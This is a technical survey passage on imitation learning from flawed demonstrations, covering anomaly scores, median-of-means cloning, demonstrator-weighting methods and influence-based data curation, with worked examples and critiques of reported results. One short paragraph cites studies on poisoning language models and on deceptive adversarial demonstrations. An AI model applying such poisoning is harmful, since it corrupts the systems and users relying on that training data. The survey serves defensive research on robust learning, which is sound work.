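
Two features then describe each stretch of a trajectory:

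- Action optimality is minus the area between two curves, the Q values of the best available actions and those of the actions taken. It is 0 if the agent always took the top-rated action, and negative otherwise.
- Sequential association is the rank correlation between the state values and time. It is 1 if the values rose throughout and −1 if they fell throughout.

An isolation forest draws a boundary around the features of normal trajectories, and anything outside counts as an anomaly.

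The name "optimality" overstates what the first feature measures. Because the network turns Q values into probabilities with a softmax, the gap between two Q values is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If 97 drivers stay in lane and 3 swerve, a policy trained by plain behavioral cloning gives those actions probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, and the gap is log(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5. The gap would be the same whether the three drivers were avoiding a pothole or looking at their phones.

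Sequential association captures how state values change over a demonstration, which single steps can't show. A car that circles the block repeatedly moves away from its destination, so its state values should fall and rise instead of climbing steadily. A car on a sensible detour around a closed road would also get a low score for this reason.

Wang and colleagues tested OIL-AD on planted anomalies and measured F1:

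| Data | Planted anomaly | OIL-AD | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lunar lander | A weaker policy | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Simulated lunar lander | Noise in the states | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Taxis in Chengdu | Detours | 80.4% | 65.2% |
| Taxis in Chengdu | Random moves | 80.4% | 45.6% |
| Ships off Australia | Detours | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Ships off Australia | Noise in the states | 45.5% | 23.7% |

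The lander has one goal, and its normal flights all come from one trained policy. Ships have many destinations and no roads to follow, and about 70% of the ship alarms were false. The detectors could well perform worse in real use, since Wang and colleagues tuned each one for the best F1, which requires labelled anomalies.

The choice of features sometimes mattered far more than the choice of detector. When Wang and colleagues gave LOF their two features instead of the raw data, its F1 rose from 22% to 91% on the weaker lander policy but fell from 28% to 21% on the ship detours.

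### Learning the reward from ranked rollouts

The rewards described so far come from demonstrators whom the method takes to be nearly optimal. Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption in a method called TRAP. They take a driving policy, add increasing amounts of random noise, and rank the resulting rollouts on the principle that more noise means worse driving. A reward network then learns to reproduce the ranking. For two rollouts with total rewards Rᵢ and Rⱼ, it models the probability that j is the better one as

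P(j better than i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

so a lead of 2 in total reward corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

TRAP also uses consequences, labeling each training drive by whether it ended in a crash or left the road, because Bastola and colleagues consider harmless anomalies to be of little interest. They copy each crashed drive several times, cutting the copies off at random points but keeping the crash label. A small language model, DistilBERT, then learns to predict the label from the observations, actions and learned rewards. Many of the copies stop well before the crash, so the classifier has to rely on early signs of trouble.

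The test used more than 14,000 simulated drives, with rules to label behaviour such as zigzagging, tailgating and sudden braking. TRAP reached an F1 of 0.82, with 90% recall and 75% precision. Isolation forest, the best of the other methods, reached 0.69. Oh and Iyengar's method scored 0.41, and its predictions correlated negatively with the labels.

TRAP's lead over isolation forest did not hold in every test. Under a medium level of simulated interference from fog, dust and sunlight, isolation forest, which used no crash labels, scored 0.83 and TRAP 0.81. When Bastola and colleagues removed the two most common kinds of anomaly from the training drives, isolation forest scored 0.89 and TRAP 0.87.

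The rules are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to find faulty demonstrations, because they depend on how the car moved and not on why. Bastola and colleagues count a turn as sudden if the sideways acceleration exceeds 0.8 m/s², a figure they took from research on passenger comfort. By that standard, a correct swerve around a child is an anomaly, and flagging it counts as a successful detection.

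### Removing or repairing part of a demonstration

Scoring each step or segment makes it possible to keep the good parts of a flawed demonstration. This matters most when data are scarce, as when a few non-experts teach a robot a long household task and nearly all of them make mistakes.

GiB, the method of Sojib and colleagues, assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones and has four steps:

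1. Train a network that compresses each state into a feature vector z, while giving low weight to whole demonstrations that are inconsistent with the majority.
2. Cut every demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a mug and putting it in a drawer. On the real robot, a script does this from cues such as the gripper opening.
3. For each subtask, compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the feature vectors in the trusted demonstrations.
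4. Score every subtask of every demonstration by its average distance from that mean, and remove the subtasks with the highest scores.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

which measures departures relative to the normal spread. Being 2 cm off counts for little where good demonstrators vary by 5 cm, and for a lot where they vary by 2 mm. Averaging over the steps of a subtask means that slow and fast demonstrators get comparable scores. The cutting is more fragile, because a user who fails and tries again produces segments that don't line up with anyone else's.

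Sojib and colleagues mixed demonstrations from one expert and five non-experts on four simulated tasks. A policy trained on all the data succeeded 65% of the time on average. Filtering with LOF raised this to 68%, removing the demonstrations known to be bad raised it to 71%, and GiB reached 73%. The average spread between training runs was about 3 points, so GiB's lead over the other filters is small.

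The gap was much larger on a real robot arm that had to put broccoli in a drawer and close it. With 40 good demonstrations and 20 that two of the researchers had deliberately spoiled, the arm completed the full task in 70% of trials after GiB, 27.5% after LOF and 15% without filtering. However, a policy trained on only the 40 good demonstrations also succeeded 15% of the time, while one trained after GiB's first step alone, which drops whole demonstrations, succeeded 45% of the time. If that step had worked perfectly, it would have left the same 40 demonstrations, and the success rate should have been close to 15%. Each policy had only 20 or 40 trials, so some of the gap between methods is probably luck.

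*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* tries to repair flagged state-action pairs instead of removing them. Two autoencoders compress states and actions separately, and LOF scores the compressed versions, which is meant to keep rare but essential grasping steps from being flagged. The method treats the lowest-scoring half of the states and the lowest-scoring half of the actions as reliable. Pairs with a reliable state and a reliable action are used to train two diffusion models, networks that turn a noisy input into a clean one in small steps. One model restores a state given the action, and the other restores an action given the state.

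If the filter flags only the state or only the action, a network estimates how noisy the flagged part is. The method leaves mild cases unchanged, and a diffusion model repairs the rest using the unflagged part. If the filter flags both, the method drops the pair because neither part is reliable enough to repair the other.

In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up an object and lift it to a target. The researchers added Gaussian noise to 20% of the states and, independently, 20% of the actions in 10,000 state-action pairs. Behaviour cloning succeeded 44% of the time on the noisy data and 91% on the repaired data. Much of this improvement depended on the filter. With the same repair procedure, success was 51% when the filter chose at random, 86% with reconstruction error, 77% with LOF on the raw data, and 92% with the combination. Repair helped less on other tasks. For example, it raised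 success from 46% to 52% for a robot hand turning a block.

The filter discarded a lot of uncorrupted data. With 20% noise applied independently to states and actions, only about 400 of the 10,000 pairs should have had both parts corrupted, but it dropped 2,638. More than 2,200 of the dropped pairs must have had at least one uncorrupted part. The task was evidently easy enough to learn from the remaining 7,362 pairs.

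The type of noise also affects whether repair helps. With uniform noise, the repaired data led to 72% success and the unrepaired data to 75%. LOF flags points that are more isolated than their neighbours, and evenly spread noise leaves few such points.

Repair also carries a risk that deletion doesn't. Suppose the filter accepts a state that shows a child in the road but flags the driver's swerve. The diffusion model would replace the swerve with an action based on what it learned from its training pairs about such states. If those pairs contain no swerves, the "repaired" demonstration could show the car driving straight on. The tests added random noise to competent behaviour, so they don't show how often this would happen.

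### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

All of these scores, except TRAP's crash predictions, measure how unfamiliar a demonstration is. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that isolation forest effectively finds geometrically isolated points, but such points are not necessarily mistakes.

The robot experiments by Xu and colleagues show the difference in practice. The robots faced unfamiliar starting conditions, such as a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, or a green towel when the demonstrations had used only white and grey ones. The policies still succeeded in more than half of these rollouts. But with thresholds set under familiar conditions, most of the scores performed worse and at times flagged nearly every success as a failure. Xu and colleagues say that many of the successes were slow or jerky and perhaps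 ought to count as failures. That may be true of some, but a person had to watch the rollouts to find out.

Errors can also resemble normal behavior. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. A robot that closes its gripper at the usual moment but on the wrong object could still score as normal.

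How a score changes over time may help separate mistakes from recoveries. In one coffee-making demonstration that Sojib and colleagues examined, the distance spiked when the robot nudged a fallen coffee pod upright, a useful move that is rare in the data. The distance then fell over the next 200 steps as the robot returned to familiar states. The researchers suggest reading a falling distance as a sign of recovery and a rising one as a sign of drift. GiB doesn't use this trend yet. It averages the distance over the whole subtask, so the nudge makes that part of the demonstration more likely to be discarded.

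## Finding demonstrations that disagree with the majority

The scores in the previous section single out unusual examples, and somebody then has to decide what to do with each one. Another group of methods skips that decision by fitting the policy or the reward so that a minority of the data has little influence on it, without first labelling anything as an anomaly. Three of the four main methods date from 2014 to 2022, and researchers tested them on small problems, so their results are history more than a guide to current practice. The methods are still worth understanding because they openly assume that most of the demonstrations are right, which newer methods often take for granted.

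### Training on the median batch

In the earlier steering example, 97 drivers steer at 0° and a sensor fault logs the other 3 at 3,000°. The mean is 90°, but the median is 0°. Statisticians measure this difference in robustness with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to a mean, but half the data must be bad to do it to a median.

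Liu and colleagues apply this idea to the training loss. Ordinary cloning minimises the average loss over all pairs, which a few pairs with huge losses can dominate. Their method, Robust Behaviour Cloning, is based on a "median of means". In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Shuffle the state-action pairs and split them into batches of b pairs each.
2. Compute the policy's average loss on each batch j, written ℓⱼ(π).
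3. Find the batch with the median loss and update the policy on that batch.
4. Repeat with new random batches.

For their proofs, Liu and colleagues use a version that compares the policy π with a rival policy π′:

min over π, max over π′, of medianⱼ [ ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) ]

The inner step looks for the rival policy π′ that beats π by the most on the median batch, and the outer step looks for the π that loses by the least. The rival can always be a copy of π, so the result is never below zero, and a result near zero means that no rival clearly fits the typical batch better than π. The expert's own policy is hard to beat on clean batches, so both policies tend to move towards it. In practice, both policies are neural networks, and training finds the batch with the median difference, then adjusts π to lower that difference and π′ to raise it.

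The batch size b must be at most 1/(3ε). If εN of the N pairs are corrupt, this rule gives at least 3εN batches, and each corrupt pair can spoil only one of them. At least two thirds of the batches are therefore clean, so the median loss lies within the range of the clean batches' losses. At ε = 0.1, the rule allows 3 pairs per batch, and a random batch is clean with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73.

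The rule becomes more restrictive as corruption grows. At ε = 0.2 it allows only one pair per batch, which leaves nothing to average. Above one third, no batch size satisfies it, although the definition of corruption that Liu and colleagues use allows any fraction below one half. If each batch still had three pairs, fewer than half of the batches would be clean once ε passed about 0.21.

### What the theorem guarantees

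Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy π̂ is from the expert's policy π_E. They measure the distance in each state by total variation (TV), which is 0 if the two policies give every action the same probability and 1 if they have no actions in common. With high probability,

average of TV(π̂, π_E)² ≤ C · ( log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ )

Here C is a constant, δ sets the chance of failure, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The proof assumes that this number is finite and that the expert's policy is one of the choices. Neither assumption has to hold for a neural network with continuous parameters.

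The first term shrinks as the data grow, at the same rate as for ordinary cloning on clean data. The second term, τ, is the final value of the min-max objective. According to Liu and colleagues, part of τ is proportional to the fraction of corruption and the rest comes from imperfect optimisation. More data at the same ε does not remove either part. Their claim that robustness comes "at no cost of statistical estimation error" applies only to the first term.

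A second theorem uses this result to bound the lost return by a constant times the square root of the same bracket, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so, ignoring the constant, the bound is informative only when the bracket is below 0.0001. A τ of about 0.1 would be a thousand times too large. The bound for ordinary cloning has the same factor.

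The bound is also an average over the states the expert visits. A state that accounts for 0.1% of those visits adds at most 0.001 to the left-hand side, even if the policy always takes the wrong action there.

### The Hopper experiments

The experimental results look much better than the bound. Liu and colleagues took 60,000 state-action pairs from trained policies on four simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper, and replaced the actions in up to 20% of them. In one version the new actions were at the limits of the allowed range, −1 or +1, and in the other they were random values in between. On Hopper, robust cloning with 20% of the data corrupted performed almost as well as ordinary cloning on clean data.

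At 15% corruption, the performance of ordinary cloning did not improve as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. The squared-error loss used in these experiments explains why. If −1 and +1 are equally likely, the corrupt actions average to zero, and the best prediction is 85% of the correct action. The robot then pushes too weakly at every step, however many examples it has.

Robust cloning is slower than ordinary cloning because it computes the loss on all the batches before it chooses one. On clean data, it took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's performance. On Hopper, for example, it took 368 seconds instead of 88.

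The correct demonstrations could easily outweigh these faults, though, because the researchers chose the corrupt pairs at random and the false actions had no consistent direction. A consistent fault, such as Bedi's early gripper release, would be a harder test. The theorem covers such faults, but the experiments didn't include any.

### What the median leaves out

The same mechanism also excludes rare correct behaviour. Of the 1,000 drives, for example, 20 (2%) include a correct emergency swerve. If batches consist of whole drives, a batch of three contains at least one of these 20 with probability 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%.

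Suppose the policy fits ordinary drives well, with an average loss of 0.1, and fits swerve drives badly, with a loss of 4.6. A batch of three ordinary drives then has a loss of 0.1, while a batch with one swerve drive has a loss of (0.1 + 0.1 + 4.6)/3 = 1.6. The batches with swerves make up the top 6% of losses, so none of them is the median and training never uses them. The policy therefore doesn't learn to swerve, and the loss on those batches stays high. Splitting the drives into single steps makes the problem worse, because swerves take up only 0.01% of the steps.

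Ordinary cloning can do better than the median in this case. If the log records the child in the road and every driver who meets one swerves, a cloned policy can learn to swerve in that state. The median is calculated from losses across the whole dataset, so comparing losses with it doesn't distinguish a fault from a rare response that every driver in that situation chose.

The min-max version has the same problem. If two policies are identical except that only one swerves for the child, their losses differ on about 6% of the batches, so the median difference is zero and the objective does not favour either policy. The policy may still learn some rare behaviour during training, because a batch on which both policies do equally badly can happen to be the median.

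Larger batches would include the rare drives more often, but the batch-size rule limits how large they can be. A type that makes up 2% of the data appears in half of the batches only if b is at least 35, and the rule then requires ε to be below 1%. In general, a correct type of behaviour has to be about twice as common as the faults before it reliably reaches the median batch.

### A fixed budget of trust

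Robust Maximum Entropy cloning, or R-MaxEnt, gives a weight to each whole demonstration. Its fullest description is in Hussein, Crowe and colleagues' *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*. Each of the D demonstrations has a weight w_d between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations that the designer trusts. The method then solves

min over w, max over π, of H_w(π)

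H_w(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how random its actions are, averaged over the states in the weighted demonstrations. For any set of weights, the inner step picks the most random policy that matches the weighted average of the demonstrations' features. This avoids building in preferences that matching the features doesn't require. The outer step then picks the weights that make this policy least random.

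Suppose three drivers reach the same fork, two go left, one goes right, and M is 2. The entropy is 0 if the method trusts the two who went left, and log 2, or about 0.69, if it trusts one driver from each side. The method therefore keeps the two who agree and gives the third a weight of zero, even if the third driver chose correctly.

Hussein and colleagues first tested this on a grid of 25 squares. In one test, the method gave two correct demonstrations equal weight and a faulty one zero weight, and the policy chose the right action 83% of the time. In another, three random demonstrations took the place of the faulty one and also got zero weight, and the policy chose correctly 92% of the time. It reached 100% with two correct demonstrations that took different routes. The correct demonstrations in the other two tests followed a single route and so covered fewer squares, which may explain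 the lower scores.

They also tested the method on two standard control tasks, making faulty demonstrations by swapping the expert's actions for the opposite ones. The method kept its performance while most demonstrations were correct and lost it once correct ones were no longer the majority.

The designer has to know M, which is nearly the same as knowing the contamination rate. For the 1,000 drives, the right budget is 970, but the 30 drives left out may not be the faulty ones, because the method leaves out those that add the most entropy. If the features record the child in the road, the swerves are consistent with one another and add little entropy, but otherwise they conflict with ordinary driving in what looks like the same state and may be the first left out. The optimisation problem is also non-convex, so the solver may stop at suboptimal weights.

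### Doubting single actions

An older method estimates how reliable each action is while it infers the reward. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, model the probability of an action as

P(a|s) = exp(α·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(α·Q(s,a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′, Q(s,a) is the action's expected total reward, and α is its reliability, between 0 and 1. At α = 0 all actions are equally likely, so the driver's choice reveals nothing about the reward.

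Suppose the driver has two actions and takes the one whose Q-value is lower by 4. If α is 1, this choice has a probability of only 1.8%, and the method would have to change the reward a lot to explain it. If α is 0.1, the probability is 40%, and the reward can stay nearly as it is.

The method needs a constraint to keep it from treating every action as unreliable. Zheng and his co-authors write α as exp(−γ²), where γ is a new variable and not the discount factor, and assume in advance that γ follows a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero, where α is 1, and long tails, so it gives full reliability the highest probability but allows a few large exceptions. In the example, α = 0.1 corresponds to a γ of about 1.5. With a prior proportional to exp(−|γ|), that value is 4.6 times less likely than zero, but it makes the observed action 22 times more probable, so the method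 classes the action as unreliable. The method alternates between estimating the reliabilities under the current reward and re-estimating the reward with less weight on unreliable actions.

In simulated grids where 10% of the trajectories were unreliable, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than one that treated every action as reliable. It was also more accurate than a version with a Gaussian prior, whose thinner tails allow fewer large exceptions.

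Zheng and colleagues then tested their method on over 3,000 taxi trips from Shenzhen, 10% of which were anomalous, either obvious detours or trips without a passenger. It predicted ordinary passenger trips better than the alternatives. A driver looking for a fare isn't making a mistake, so the trips without a passenger were faulty only as examples of how to reach a destination quickly, which is what the researchers wanted to learn.

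### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When the data record who gave each demonstration, a method can assess each demonstrator rather than each action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) describes IRLEED, which assumes that demonstrator i acts on a personal reward r + dᵢ, where r is the true reward that everyone shares and dᵢ is that person's bias. A separate parameter, βᵢ, measures precision, or how consistently the person picks actions that score well under the personal reward. For example, a careless driver has a low βᵢ, and a driver who overvalues speed has a large dᵢ.

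IRLEED fits all of these together and gives precise demonstrators more influence on r. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that, in their model, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all data as coming from one expert, does only as well as the average demonstrator. In a simulated lunar lander with careless and biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.28 times the return of the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 times for the method it builds on.

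The gains were smaller in a harder case, where Beliaev and Pedarsani gave the learner one Hopper trajectory from each of three policies, whose returns were 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED beat the underlying method on this mixture, but did worse than when it learned from the best trajectory alone.

The data can't fully separate the shared reward from the biases. Adding some amount to r and subtracting it from every dᵢ leaves each personal reward unchanged, so the fit doesn't change either. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the solution is not unique and give no guarantee of finding the true reward. To choose among the solutions, they penalise the squares of the biases. In the simplest case, this makes the shared reward the average of the personal ones. If every driver in town underweights stop signs, the learned reward will too. In their grid experiments, they drew each demonstrator's bias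 at random around zero, so the biases tended to cancel out and the experiments could not show this problem.

### When the majority is wrong

Some papers state the majority assumption as a condition. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) requires more than half of the data to come from the expert and calls this typical for learning from noisy data. Pan and colleagues tested that method on data that did not meet this condition.

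In the first set of tests, about half of the state-action pairs were good. On a simulated four-legged robot, the robust method had a return of 102. Plain GAIL, which has no protection against bad data, reached 1,387, and GAIL trained on only the good pairs reached 5,660. In a second set, only about 10% of the pairs were good. Across the two sets, the robust method did worse than plain GAIL in five of eight comparisons, so a robust method can be worse than no protection when the assumption is broken.

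Pan and colleagues' method, which uses demonstrator identities and a few expert checks, scored 5,932 on the four-legged robot when only 10% of the data was good. So good behaviour can be a small minority of the demonstrations if the learner can identify it by something other than how common it is.

Test-time reinforcement learning provides another test of the assumption. A language model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this can fail. The sample may be too small to show which answer the model really gives most often, which more votes can fix, or that answer may be wrong however many votes are taken.

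A bound from Wang et al. for yes-or-no questions shows that adding votes helps only when the model is right more than half the time. If the model is right 60% of the time, the majority is wrong at most 13% of the time with 101 votes and at most 0.2% with 301. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong at least 87% of the time with 101 votes and at least 99.8% with 301, so the larger vote is more stable but almost certainly wrong. Wang et al. add that one generally can't tell that this has happened without outside supervision.

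*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply as questions get harder, which is also where help would be most useful. Training then makes the wrong answer more frequent, so its majority grows in the next round.

The same arithmetic applies if 95% of drivers in the town roll through stop signs. The median batch then shows drivers rolling through, R-MaxEnt favors the drivers who agree with each other, and the sparse-noise method treats a full stop as an unreliable action. Recording ten times as many drivers would only make the methods learn the bad habit more consistently.

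### A fraction or a number

All of this measures contamination as a fraction of the data, but the number of bad examples sometimes matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can affect language models of different sizes. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the percentage of poisoned data determined the success of another kind of attack. The type of bad data matters too. *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025) found that deceptive demonstrations can do far more harm than the same amount of random noise.

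The effect of faulty examples on cloning depends partly on how many correct examples cover the same situations. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 drives pass a particular junction, including all 30 faulty ones, which make the same mistake there. The contamination rate is 3% overall but 75% at the junction, where the cloned policy will usually be wrong. Adding 9,000 sound drives on other roads lowers the overall rate to 0.3% but leaves the junction at 75%. If 360 of those new drives passed the junction instead, the rate there would fall to 7.5%.

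Extra clean data dilutes a fault only if it covers the same states, in which case the percentage of faulty demonstrations is a good guide to the damage. Otherwise, 30 faulty drives do about as much damage in a dataset of 10,000 as in one of 1,000. A low overall contamination rate is therefore weak evidence about any particular junction, and so is a guarantee that depends on that rate.

One could look for a majority at each junction separately, but rare situations have few demonstrations to count. If three drives each have an independent 10% chance of being faulty, at least two will be faulty only 2.8% of the time. But drivers' mistakes are often not independent, because a confusing junction can mislead all three drivers in the same way.

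## Judging a demonstration by its effect on the learner

The most direct way to find out whether a demonstration helps is to train the policy with and without it and compare the results. This test does not measure how rare the demonstration is. But testing 1,000 demonstrations takes 1,000 extra training runs, and removing one of them will often change the policy less than retraining with a different random seed. Researchers therefore estimate the effect without retraining.

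### The influence function

The influence function predicts how the trained parameters would change if one example were given slightly more weight in the training loss. Let θ be the parameters that minimise the average loss L over n training examples, and let ℓ(z) be the loss on one example z.

1. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero, so ∇L = 0.
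2. Give z a small extra weight ε. The quantity to minimise becomes L + ε·ℓ(z), and its gradient at the old parameters is ε∇ℓ(z), which is usually not zero.
3. Moving the parameters by Δ changes the gradient of L by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The new minimum is where HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z).
4. A target measure f, such as the success rate, changes by about ∇f·Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

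influence(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so f should change by about −influence(z)/n.

In the earlier steering example, 97 drivers steer at 0°, 3 steer at 30°, and the policy learns the mean, 0.9°. With a loss of ½(θ − a)² for a driver who steers at angle a, H is 1 and the gradient for one of the three is 0.9 − 30 = −29.1. The formula gives a change of −0.291° when that driver is removed, which moves the policy to 0.609°. The actual mean of the remaining 99 drivers is 60/99, or about 0.606°.

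Whether that move is an improvement depends on f. It helps if the road is clear and hurts if the three drivers were avoiding a pothole. The recordings alone don't show which is true, so the target measure is needed to decide.

Unusual examples tend to have large effects in one direction or the other. The gradient for each of the 97 drivers who steer at 0° is only 0.9, so removing one of the three unusual drivers moves the policy about 32 times as far as removing one of the 97.

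The prediction is this accurate because the loss is a simple parabola. A neural network's loss has many minima, and training often stops before it reaches one. The Hessian is also far too large to store, with a trillion entries for a network of a million parameters. Practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

### Influence on success

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's average return, J, as the target measure. A rollout has a return of +1 if the robot completes the task and −1 if it fails. J is difficult to use because it depends on how the world responds to the robot, which has no known formula.

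They get around this with a standard result from reinforcement learning. The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities, and only the former depend on the parameters. The gradient of a probability P is P times the gradient of log P, so

∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(a′|s′) ]

where the sum runs over the steps (s′, a′) of the rollout τ. Putting this into the influence formula gives, apart from a factor for length,

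influence(demonstration) = E[ R(τ) · Σ Σ A ]

with A = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s,a). The double sum pairs every step of the rollout with every step (s, a) of the demonstration. A measures how much extra weight on the demonstrated step would raise the log-probability of the action that the robot took in the rollout. A demonstration therefore gains credit for making the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and loses credit for doing the same in failed ones.

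CUPID trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it 25 times on a real robot or 100 times in simulation, scores every demonstration and removes those with the lowest scores. The same scoring can be used to select the best demonstrations from a new batch.

In one test, only a minority of the demonstrations used the correct strategy. A robot arm had to tuck a box under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the box into place, and in 40 it picked the box up and repositioned it first. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. Without curation, the trained policy always slid the box and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the success rate was 84–88%, about as good as when the researchers favoured the pick-up demonstrations by hand.

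With two other filters, the policy still slid the object instead of picking it up. One filter, DemInf, favors demonstrations that are varied as a group but individually predictable. The other was a version of CUPID with an added penalty for demonstrations whose influence values contain outliers. Both rated the pick-up demonstrations as lower quality because those demonstrations varied more. The CUPID penalty had improved results on a rope-tying task, where the erratic demonstrations were in fact worse.

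The box result is odd because CUPID's scores were useful even though the policy always failed. A tiny change to such a policy normally leaves it failing, so the exact gradient of J is zero and so is every demonstration's influence. The scores were probably useful because of an approximation. For the type of policy in these experiments, Agia and colleagues replace the log-probability with a different function of the network's output, and A then behaves like a measure of similarity between a demonstration and a rollout. With every return at −1, the demonstrations most similar to the failures score lowest, which is a sensible rule but not quite the quantity in the derivation.

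In another test, CUPID removed demonstrations that were both common and correct. The arm had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if the book stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top. Against a white background, 60 of the 80 demonstrations showed a horizontal pull, and the policy learned to associate that motion with the background. It often pulled horizontally even with a second book on top, which then fell. CUPID removed many of the horizontal pulls recorded against white, and success rose from 44% to 84%. No inspection of those demonstrations one at a time would have found anything wrong with them. (These rates come from 25 trials each, so they are rough.)

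Demonstrations with low quality ratings can still help the learner. On simulated tasks with human quality ratings, DemInf selected higher-rated demonstrations than CUPID, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. On one of these tasks, removing almost any demonstration, including low-rated ones, made the policy worse.

### Influence on trusted demonstrations

Rollouts take time, and a bad policy can break things. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, mostly do without them. Their method, QoQ, uses a small validation set of trusted demonstrations, usually 10, and asks which training examples reduce the loss on it. It leaves out the Hessian and rescales every gradient to length 1:

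g(s,a) = ∇log π(a|s) / ‖∇log π(a|s)‖

score(s,a) = max over validation pairs (s′,a′) of g(s′,a′)·g(s,a)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and is high if a training step that makes the example more likely also makes some validation pair more likely. The rescaling prevents a rare example from getting a more extreme score just because the policy fits it badly.

QoQ takes the maximum over the validation pairs, whereas the ordinary influence function would average over them. Lee and colleagues argue that most validation pairs are irrelevant to any given example, since picking up an object has little to do with turning a screw, so averaging adds noise.

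Scoring training steps by their average similarity to the validation pairs can rank rare behaviour below ordinary behaviour, even when scoring by maximum similarity ranks it above. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 validation pairs come from an emergency swerve. A swerve in the training data has a similarity of 0.9 with those 10 pairs and −0.05 with the rest, so its average is about −0.04 and its maximum is 0.9. An ordinary lane-keeping step has a similarity of 0.5 with the 990 ordinary pairs and 0 with the swerve pairs, so its average is about 0.5 and its maximum is 0.5.

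This only works if the validation set contains a swerve. If 2% of drives include one and the designer picks 10 validation drives at random, the chance that none of them includes a swerve is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The maximum also doesn't account for harm, so an example that helps with one validation pair and hurts with the other 999 scores as high as if it had hurt with none.

QoQ then averages the scores over each trajectory and keeps the trajectories with the highest averages. This loses most of the advantage of scoring individual steps, because a three-second swerve hardly changes the average of a ten-minute drive. But Lee and colleagues had a good reason for averaging. When they selected single steps, they got too many moments of grasping and lost the reaching motions and some of the less common ways to succeed.

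The baselines were two retrieval methods, which keep training data that resembles the validation data in a learned feature space. In simulation, the training set had 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a drinks can in the right bin. Successful attempts made up 99.4% of QoQ's selection, against 67.8% for the better baseline. The policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded 99.2% of the time, against 76.0% for the best baseline policy. On a real arm that had to grasp a banana, the success rates were 86.7% with QoQ and 56.7% with the best baseline. On the banana task, taking the maximum gave better results than averaging.

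Those tests were fairly easy, because the unwanted demonstrations were outright failures and Lee and colleagues kept exactly as many trajectories as there were successes. They don't show whether QoQ can distinguish a rare success from a subtle fault. A harder test used 80 successful demonstrations with other objects to train a policy for moving a banana. The policy succeeded 93.3% of the time when trained on the half that QoQ scored highest, but only 20% of the time with one of the retrieval methods.

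QoQ can also use rollouts as its validation set. In a cabinet-opening task, the first policy succeeded in 5 of 20 rollouts. Lee and colleagues scored each demonstration against the 5 successes, subtracted its score against the 15 failures, and trained a better policy on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations.

### Learning from the robot's own failures

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, avoid gradients altogether. Their method, Demo-SCORE, starts with demonstrations that all succeeded and looks for the ones that the robot can't imitate reliably:

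1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save copies of it at several points during training.
2. Run each copy and record whether each rollout succeeds.
3. For every copy except the last, train a small classifier to predict from a single state whether the rollout will succeed. Keep the classifier that predicts the last copy's rollouts best.
4. Average that classifier's predictions over the states of each demonstration. Discard the demonstration if its average is no higher than the average over the rollouts that the classifier trained on.
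5. Train a new policy on what remains.

The average success rate on a simulated peg task fell from 94.4% to 88.5% when the classifiers were not tested on a different copy's rollouts.

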